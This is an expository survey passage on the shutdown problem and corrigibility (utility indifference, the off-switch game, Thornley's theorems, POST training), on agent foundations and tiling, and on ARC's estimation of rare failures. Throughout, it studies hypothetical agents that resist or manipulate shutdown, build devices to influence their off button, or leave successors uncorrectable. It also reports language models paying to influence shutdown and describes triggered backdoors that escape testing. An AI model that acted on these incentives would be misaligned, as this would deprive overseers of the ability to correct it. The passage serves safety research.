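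### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. A clever enough system would take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent to the outcome, so that it had no reason to interfere.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proposes that a system should tolerate or assist correction, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserve these behaviours when it changes itself or builds new systems. The paper then studies the simpler problem of an agent with a shutdown button.

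A fixed reward for shutting down does not work. If it is too low, the agent will pay to prevent the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will press the button itself, or behave badly enough that people press it. So Soares and colleagues considered a reward that adjusts. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work, U_S one that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

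f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The correction f(a) pays the agent what it would have expected from normal work and subtracts what it expects from shutdown. The two cases are then worth the same in expectation, so the agent will not sacrifice any normal work to make one more likely than the other. After someone presses the button, f(a) is fixed and the agent can only maximise U_S, so it shuts down. Even so, the agent fails three of the five requirements:

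| Requirement | What the indifferent agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Shut down when someone presses the button | Shuts down |
| Do not prevent the pressing | Will remove a device that would press the button after good news |
| Do not cause the pressing | Will build a device that presses the button after bad news |
| Make only successors and subsystems that also obey | Will spend nothing on making them obey |
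| Otherwise maximise U_N | Does so, but as if nobody will ever press the button |

The failures in the second and third rows come from the condition "not pressed" in the formula. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 units of utility for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The correction then gives the agent 10 even when the coin lands tails and the arm shuts it down. An agent without access to its button could get the same effect by committing to do something destructive whenever it was unlucky.

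The failure with successors has a different cause. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. A feature that stops the machinery on command would reduce the value of normal work from 100 to 99. Without the feature, pressing the button would lead to damage that U_S values at −1,000. The correction fully compensates the agent for that damage, so the agent expects 100 without the feature and 99 with it, and leaves the feature out.

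Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about successors, because compensating the agent for losses under shutdown is central to the method. It is also not obvious how the agent should shut down safely if it is halfway through constructing a building.

Another response is to drop the third requirement. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the system's final goal, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this problem is less serious than it looks.

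### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine with an incentive to keep its off switch working. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

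Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which.

| Machine's choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability e | 6 − 10e |

An error either blocks a good action or allows a bad one, and makes the outcome worse by 10 either way. The machine therefore defers only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if it assigns probability p to the action being good, where p is at least 0.5, it defers only if e is below 1 − p, the probability that its own best guess is wrong. If p is 0.99, it defers only to people who err less than 1 per cent of the time.

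Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A machine never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, but it has reason to defer to a fallible one only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this result for several models of human error. But a machine that is supposed to learn what people want will become less uncertain over time, so it will have less reason to defer.

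This is dangerous if the machine is learning the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues had already described a system whose programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what produces that satisfaction. The system would carefully study whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether the programmers described the goal correctly.

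Sven Neth's *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025) gives two further reasons why a machine might not defer. First, it might not value learning. Free information never has negative expected value for an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but it can under other decision rules, such as some that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Second, even a machine that values learning may not be certain that it will learn the human's actual preferences.

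The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). A small example shows what can happen. A machine wants to run a program, and the value to the human depends on the program and the computer:

| | New computer | Old computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New program | +8 | −2 |
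| Old program | −6 | +4 |

The four combinations are equally likely. The machine can see only the program, and the human can see only the computer. If the machine always asks, the human can do no better than to agree every time, for an average of 1. They do better if the machine runs new programs without asking. When it does ask, the human knows the program is old, so she can block it on the new computer and allow it on the old one, for an average of 2.5. No other strategy does as well unless they can share more information. But the machine now bypasses her whenever the program is new, including when she would have stopped it if she had known everything. Neither of them has made a mistake, and both want the same outcome. Garber and colleagues also found that adding a limited channel of communication can make the machine defer less, even though it never lowers the value the two can achieve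 together.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked how far an agent's preferences must depart from ordinary rationality for it to leave its shutdown button alone. He proved three theorems, which imply that anyone who wants to be sure an agent will not tamper with the button must be sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

The first theorem applies to an agent that meets three technical consistency conditions, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it stays on, and to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down.

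The second theorem shows that most useful agents will have one of these preferences. It assumes that preferences are transitive, independent of what else is available, and complete. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, so that improving either would make the agent prefer it. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If more facts are always better within each length, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs.

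The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for a larger gain later, will in some cases also give up something now to control the button later. A more patient agent will give up more. Patience and a fine sense of better and worse make an agent useful, so developers can't simply remove them.

Developers could try training an agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that they could be confident of success, because whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an agent may postpone its shutdown by satisfying its user or by manipulating them, and only manipulation is objectionable.

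### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until shutdown. The agent prefers five facts to three in lives of equal length. But it chooses at random between a short life and a long one, and it still does so if the long life improves from three facts to five. People's preferences sometimes have smaller gaps of this kind. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

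Thornley derives from POST and some further conditions that the agent will act as if it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. It will therefore not give anything up to prevent shutdown, even if it prefers more paperclips when comparing trajectories of the same length. The proposal is attractive mainly because it doesn't require developers to have instilled the right values.

One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could lose out through a series of trades and might complete its preferences to avoid this. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs to know that it is possible.

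To train such an agent, developers run it repeatedly through the same environment and pay it less for choosing a length it has often chosen before. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that chose the short life twice gets 0.9 times the basic reward for choosing it again, and 1.11 times for choosing the long one. It cannot remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing at random.

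Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. Agents trained in simple grid worlds chose fairly randomly between lengths in unfamiliar grids, and collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than ordinary agents, by 11 or 18 per cent depending on the training algorithm. The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, and tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each length to make a longer life more likely.

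| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of choosing the long life | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

The second row matters most because the training questions had not covered such cases. The models changed in the predicted direction, but the theory requires that the agent never pay, and both models still gave substantial probability to paying. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, training reduced the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. These results are promising for such a simple method, but choosing from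 a list of hypothetical lives is very different from running a company's servers.

Thorstad's main objection is that POST agents perform worse than ordinary ones. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 99 in a long one. A POST agent averages 50, while an ordinary agent gets 99. Yet both score perfectly on Cullen's measure of usefulness, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the length of life it chose. The loss grows without limit as the long life offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Part of the loss is intended, since the method is meant to avoid agents that extend their own lives to collect more coins. But the loss would be a drawback in jobs where people want the agent to keep itself running.

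POST also leaves the problem of successors open. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors conceded that an agent would create subagents if that helped at every trajectory length, with no guarantee that they would be neutral too. The reply was that an exact copy would inherit the neutrality, and that the agent wouldn't pay to hide what it was doing, so people could probably intervene, though only if they noticed. Thornley also restricts the proposal to shutdown, so it does not cover modification or the repair of safety measures. He describes it as a third line of defence.

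### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024, the researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility a system's only goal, rather than adding indifference about shutdown to a system with other goals. The system would do useful work because the people in charge had asked for it, and would have no separate aim that shutdown could frustrate. It would also have a reason to make its successors correctable, a reason that neither utility indifference nor POST provides.

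But the system would then depend entirely on having the right concept of correction, including the difference between informing people and manipulating them. POST was designed to avoid relying on such a complicated concept. A slightly wrong version could also cause problems. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. And a perfectly corrigible system would serve whoever controlled it, whatever their intentions. Harms himself later published a list of serious flaws in the proposal.

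### What a solution would have to prove

Thornley expects a solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that these conditions lead it to allow shutdown, and a way of training agents to satisfy them. The proof would have to cover goals that nobody intended. Let Γ be the set of goals that the training method could leave in a system. The aim is then

P(interference | G, E) ≤ δ for every goal G in Γ and every environment E in which people will use the system

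Here interference means ignoring a request to shut down, manipulating people's decision about whether to make one, or creating a successor that would do either. The bound δ must apply to the whole period of use. A system with a 1 per cent chance of resisting each request, independently of the others, would have a 63 per cent chance of resisting at least one of the first hundred. The system must also remain useful enough that developers would not prefer an unsafe alternative.

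Some recent papers prove parts of this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts any goal from a certain class into a version that accepts updates. Under a further condition, an optimal policy for the new goal simply moves the probability of refusing an update to accepting it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves corrigibility for a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, then extends the result to agents that create other agents. If the learning and planning errors are small, the probability of violating a safety requirement stays bounded. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the off-switch game with Thornley's idea of incomplete preferences, and adds utilities in which some considerations outweigh any amount of others.

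These results assume that the designer has specified a goal or a set of values. Training a network on such a goal doesn't guarantee that the network learns it, as the agents that ran past the coin showed. Testing whether a system chooses randomly between short and long lives wouldn't establish whether it had learned the goal either, because a system that already had the goal of avoiding shutdown could choose randomly until training ended.

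## Agency: reasoning by a system that is part of its world

In most of the proofs about shutdown, the agent is separate from its surroundings. It takes in information and chooses actions, but otherwise stays the same. A real AI system runs on computers that it may be able to affect, in a world that contains people studying it and perhaps copies of it. Agent foundations is the study of how much of the standard theory of rational choice still applies to such a system.

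### An ideal agent outside its world

The usual starting point is AIXI, a model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o and a numerical reward r. It does not know what the environment is, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far. At step k it chooses

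a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_{q: U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum represents AIXI's beliefs. U is a universal computer, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The sum adds the weights of all programs that would output exactly those observations and rewards given the actions a_1 to a_m. A program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The rest of the formula describes how AIXI plans. AIXI averages over what the environment might return, assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, and picks the present action with the highest expected total reward up to the last step, m.

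No computer program can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, but AIXI is useful because it precisely defines ideal learning and planning under certain assumptions. The most important is that the agent is outside its environment, so nothing that happens there can change how it reasons. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not simulated by the game.

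### What goes wrong inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, listed what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about:

| What AIXI assumes | An embedded agent's situation | The problem this creates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The world is a function from actions to results | The agent's choice is one more fact about the world | Working out what would happen if it did something it will not do |
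| The agent can hold every possible world in mind | The agent is smaller than the world | Reasoning well when none of its models is exactly right |
| The agent stays the same | It can rewrite itself or build a successor | Knowing when to trust a more capable successor |
| The agent has no parts | Its parts may pursue aims of their own | Searching for solutions without creating rival optimisers, such as the mesa-optimisers discussed earlier |

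A simple choice illustrates the first problem. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it knows its own source code. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. An agent that searches for long enough will take the five, even though the ten is worth more.

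The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If P is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the five. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and it takes the five.

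One remedy is for the agent to act at random occasionally, so that it learns what each action leads to. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a rare random action may have different results from the same action done habitually. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the employer can read its source code. The employer may overlook a one-off random theft, so the agent could learn that stealing is profitable. But if it then became the kind of agent that steals, nobody would hire it.

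Another remedy is to have AIXI treat its own actions as data, produced by the same laws as everything else. Theorists had usually assumed that this would fail, but according to Wyeth and Hutter nobody had analysed it in detail. They call this agent joint AIXI and study it in a very simple environment, where the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. They prove that for some sequence of choices, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its choice. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI that probability stays above a fixed positive number.

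The failure depends on how joint AIXI treats the end of a sequence. Its predictions for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one, because it reserves some probability for the sequence ending. When Wyeth and Hutter rescale the predictions to add up to one, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. So in the copying example, the missing probability must have gone to the sequence ending, not to the wrong reward. The proof of the failure also lets an adversary pick actions that joint AIXI might never pick itself. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice is still an open question.

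### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A learning problem is realisable if the agent gives the true environment nonzero probability. An agent much smaller than the world can rarely assume this, and without it Bayesian updating may never converge. Suppose an agent believes that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the agent will favour one of its two false hypotheses by odds of around 2^100 to 1. If the flips continue forever, the agent will switch between the two hypotheses infinitely often.

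Bayesian learning still offers one guarantee in such cases. If a hypothesis started with a probability of 1/1,024, the agent's total prediction error will never exceed that hypothesis's by more than ten bits. But Demski and Garrabrant note that this guarantee covers only predictions. The known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realisability.

The assumption can fail even without any difference in size. AIXI considers only hypotheses that are computable in a certain sense, and AIXI itself is not computable in that sense. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) observes that if the environment contains another AIXI, the first AIXI cannot consider the true environment as a hypothesis, so two ideal agents cannot correctly model each other.

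Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, solve this problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when any definite answer would cause a contradiction, as when a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. Agents with access to a reflective oracle can include each other among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underappreciated, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, so reflective oracles do not help an agent that is smaller than its world.

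### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with non-realisability by asking less of each hypothesis. AXRP (2021), a podcast, introduced it as a change to Bayesian decision theory for two kinds of case: environments that lie outside anything the agent can consider, and environments that can simulate what the agent will do. Instead of a single probability distribution, a belief is a set Ψ of distributions. The set is convex, which means that it includes every mixture of its members. The agent values a plan with reward f by its worst expectation over the set,

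E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

and chooses the plan for which this is highest.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's probability of landing heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.7. A ticket costs 5 and pays 10 if it wins. The agent's expected gain is 10p − 5 from a ticket on heads and 5 − 10p from a ticket on tails.

| Choice | Expected gain if p = 0.4 | Expected gain if p = 0.7 | Worst case | Bayesian who treats every p in the range as equally likely |
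| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket on heads | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ticket on tails | 1 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian buys a ticket on heads. The infra-Bayesian agent would not buy either ticket separately at this price. It would pay up to 4 for heads and up to 3 for tails, but up to 10 for both together, because one of them is certain to win.

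This makes the agent cautious about what it cannot predict, while still letting it use what it can predict. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how its arms and the objects it handles move. The people around it are much harder to predict, and their behaviour may change in response to what the robot did earlier, so the robot represents their behaviour only as a set of possibilities.

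An agent usually has to learn which set is right. Let M be a hypothesis that assigns a set of distributions to each action, and let V_M be the highest expected reward per round that the agent could guarantee itself if it knew that M was true. Its regret over T rounds is

Regret = max over environments consistent with M of (T · V_M − expected total reward)

Suppose the tickets are now free, the agent takes one each round, and p is either always between 0.4 and 0.7 or always between 0.1 and 0.3. Heads guarantees an expected payoff of at least 4 per round in the first case, and tails guarantees at least 7 in the second. An agent that always took heads could get as little as 1 per round in the second case, so its regret could grow by 6 every round. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

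Appel and Kosoy's method for learning the right set imitates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the market's forecasts stray outside the set that the hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about reward. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep profiting from the market's errors, which limits those errors. With a million hypotheses, there is a 99 per cent chance that the forecasts' total error, measured by squared Hellinger distance, will be at most about 19, however many rounds there are. The agent then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help to distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

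The best-known setting to which they apply this is a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary chooses what happens after each action from a set of allowed distributions. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than

H · √(S³AT)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew with T^(2/3).

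The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations, and the total reward per episode is limited to 1 in a certain sense. Because of that limit, the bound guarantees nothing until the number of episodes, T, exceeds H²S³A. A small problem with 20 steps, 10 states and 4 actions would need more than 1.6 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

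Two of the assumptions matter more for alignment. The first is that every episode starts afresh, so a mistake can harm the agent for at most one episode, whereas alignment theorists worry about mistakes that nobody can undo. The second is that the reward depends only on what the agent observes, so a picture of a diamond in front of the camera earns as much as a real diamond. The theory also still requires a form of realisability, because the real environment must stay within one of the agent's sets. A set that allows anything is sure to contain the real environment, but the agent can then guarantee only the lowest possible reward.

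Infra-Bayesianism grew out of what *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) calls Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to base alignment on mathematical guarantees about learning agents. David Matolcsi, who wrote a mostly critical review of the theory in 2023, went through its proofs in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. He concluded that the general guarantees then available were "pretty weak", though he thought it plausible that the theory brought the question closer to an answer. Appel and Kosoy's bounds partly address this criticism, since they also give a general criterion for which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at a reasonable rate. They don't address the more basic doubt about whether the first dangerous AI systems will be coherent enough for any such ideal to describe them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement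 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) moves towards practice, but an agent designed to do well in the worst case should outperform others there. It would be more informative to know how much reward such agents give up in ordinary conditions.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can rewrite itself could remove a property that makes it safe. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is never motivated to change it, so that the property repeats from one version of the agent to the next. Utility indifference does not tile, because an indifferent agent will make no effort to ensure that its successors obey the shutdown button.

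Theorists first studied tiling in agents that act only on proofs. Suppose agent A does nothing unless it can prove, in a formal system F, that the action is safe. It is considering switching on agent B, which follows the same rule. B is supposed to find actions that A would not have thought of, so A cannot check them one by one. It needs to prove a general statement:

For every action x, if F proves that x is safe, then x is safe.

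But by Löb's theorem, if F proves this about an action, it also proves that the action is safe. A could then prove that every action is safe, including releasing a poison. So if F is sound, A cannot prove that B is trustworthy, even though B reasons exactly as A does. For the same reason, A cannot prove that its own future reasoning will be trustworthy.

A could trust a successor that used a weaker formal system, because F may be able to prove a weaker system sound. But each generation would then use a weaker system than the last, and successors are usually built to be more capable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two earlier constructions in which an endless series of agents avoids this decline, and calls them clever but nonstandard. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge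 and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that do not. Trusting successors without proof is no better, as Demski and Garrabrant show with an agent that puts off a task forever because a later version of itself can always do it.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

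A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why this helps with tiling. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. But an ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse to pay, since paying then only loses money. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

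Demski and colleagues' first theorem is about a version of UDT that chooses its entire policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it decides. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally valuable alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already settled all its future choices does not need to trust anyone.

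A more realistic agent makes each choice when it arises, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and won't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times or $5 for pressing red both times. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too. Demski and colleagues' second theorem covers this kind of agent, but only by assuming that it never fails to coordinate in this way. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", and they describe all their results as sketches.

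A third theorem uses more detailed assumptions but, according to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, still requires logical omniscience, which is knowledge of everything that follows from one's beliefs. That paper tries to replace omniscience with learning. If its proofs are correct, the benefit that an agent wrongly sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average over time. The agent could still make occasional mistakes, however, and a single one might be enough to permanently delete a safety property.

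UDT also needs a prior, an initial set of beliefs that covers every situation the agent might meet. In *coherent care*, Demski calls this a real drawback and says it seems serious when an agent's concepts change as it learns. He considers such changes important for trust between people and AI systems. Tiling also helps only if the property it preserves is a good one. A system that learnt the wrong goal in training would preserve that goal just as reliably.

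### Whether trial and error has made the theory unnecessary

Developers have built systems that write software and carry out long tasks without solving any of these problems. For example, language models could choose ten dollars over five before anyone had solved the five-and-ten problem. This is strong evidence that people can build capable AI without understanding agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, has since closed its theory work.

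It is weaker evidence about whether they can predict what they have built. Demski and Garrabrant had already remarked that people understand optimisation only through methods that amount to "finding a bunch of stuff that we don't understand" and checking whether it works. This fairly describes how developers train neural networks. The method works when failures do little harm and are easy to notice. Developers cannot safely use it to find out whether a very capable system would keep accepting correction after redesigning itself.

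The history of the steam engine supports both sides. Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not work out the maximum efficiency of any heat engine until 1824. The builders had managed without his theory, but tinkering could not have established a limit for engines that nobody had built. Carnot did, however, have a century of working engines to think about, whereas AIXI and UDT did not come from studying trained networks, and it is unclear how closely any network resembles them.

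The importance of the objection also depends on the theory's purpose. In *coherent care*, Demski distinguishes using decision theory to design good decision procedures from using it to explain agency as it occurs in the world. The success of trial and error mostly weakens the case for the first aim, since developers no longer write decision procedures by hand, and it gives people pursuing the second aim much more to explain.

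Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* argues that the field fits neither the classical picture of science nor that of mathematics. In that picture, scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, then test its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which do not have to describe anything real. The theorems of agent foundations matter only if they are true of real agents, but the field did not begin with observations to explain. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his own work.

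That may be true of his work, but researchers could test parts of the theory. If language models behave like ordinary agents in counterfactual mugging, they will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. The theory implies that such an agent would tell itself to pay if it could edit its own instructions before the toss. Researchers could give current models that chance. If the models refused to pay and also left their instructions unchanged, that would be evidence against the view that agents notice and repair their own inconsistencies.

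## Assurance: predicting behaviour that nobody has tested

Suppose that developers have done their best with values, concepts, goals and correction, and now have a trained system in front of them. They still need to know whether they succeeded. The obvious way to find out is to run the system on many inputs and look for failures, but this works badly when failures are rare. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that N random tests all miss the failure is

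(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, a tester needs about 1/p trials to expect to see one failure. When p is one in a million, a million tests still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures, and it takes about three million to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Even a billion tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of three in a billion. At that rate, a system that answered ten billion requests a day would fail about thirty times daily.

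The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations in which people will use the system. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that keeps checking the date, behaves perfectly until 2032 and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but an intelligent model might notice other details that do not fit. A cleaner example uses a cryptographic hash function, a quick calculation that is extremely hard to run backwards. If a model misbehaves only when its input hashes to a long string of zeros, testers who have all its parameters may still be unable to find one such input. The failure rate is then almost zero in testing but could be high in use if somebody who already knows a suitable input sends it.

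### Estimates from structure

ARC, where Hilton works, wants to calculate such probabilities from a model's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* begins with a simple training scheme. Let M be the model and C a "catastrophe detector", perhaps built from weaker AI systems, that outputs 1 if an output of M is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for a distribution D of inputs that raises

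E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

and at the same time train M to lower it. The scheme has two obvious weaknesses. A model cleverer than the detector might fool it. And even with a perfect detector, estimating this quantity by sampling would take far too long if catastrophes were rare. Most of ARC's current work is on the second weakness.

Suppose the detector outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18, and it would take around 10^18 samples to see one. But somebody who knew about this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than this estimate.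 Multiplying the probabilities therefore requires a reason to treat the conditions as independent.

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the structure of the network rather than from the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. The term has no formal definition. As an example, suppose a function takes 20 input bits, the only available argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because it has no reason to extend those hundred results to the other million inputs. The rule that produces this odd-looking answer also prevents the estimator from concluding that a model is safe because it behaved well a hundred times. If the function does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation,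 and an estimator given that explanation could also return 1.

The explanation is a string of data, possibly as large as the network, that an algorithm reads. ARC wants it to describe the network completely, but it need not make sense to a person. Most interpretability research instead tries to give people a partial understanding of a network.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such estimates can always keep up with sampling. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where x is the input to average over and c is some further context. For every architecture there should be an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π not much longer than θ for which

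E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]

for every tolerance ε. The right-hand side is the error that a sampler would expect after 1/ε² runs, and G may take only about as long as those runs would. The context c prevents a trick. Without it, π could simply contain the answer, but no short string can contain the answers for every possible c.

ARC gives an example of why this might be true. A circuit takes 100 input bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50. An estimator with an explanation showing that only ten bits matter can run all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. But if it has time to run only 512, it must estimate the rest and will do little better than a sampler. This is why the principle is only that an estimator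 can match sampling in general. ARC hopes for a much larger advantage in trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure.

### From an estimate to a changed model

An explanation would be useless if nobody could find it. A second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that tracks training and builds the explanation as gradient descent builds the network, using a similar amount of compute. If that worked, it would roughly double the compute needed for training.

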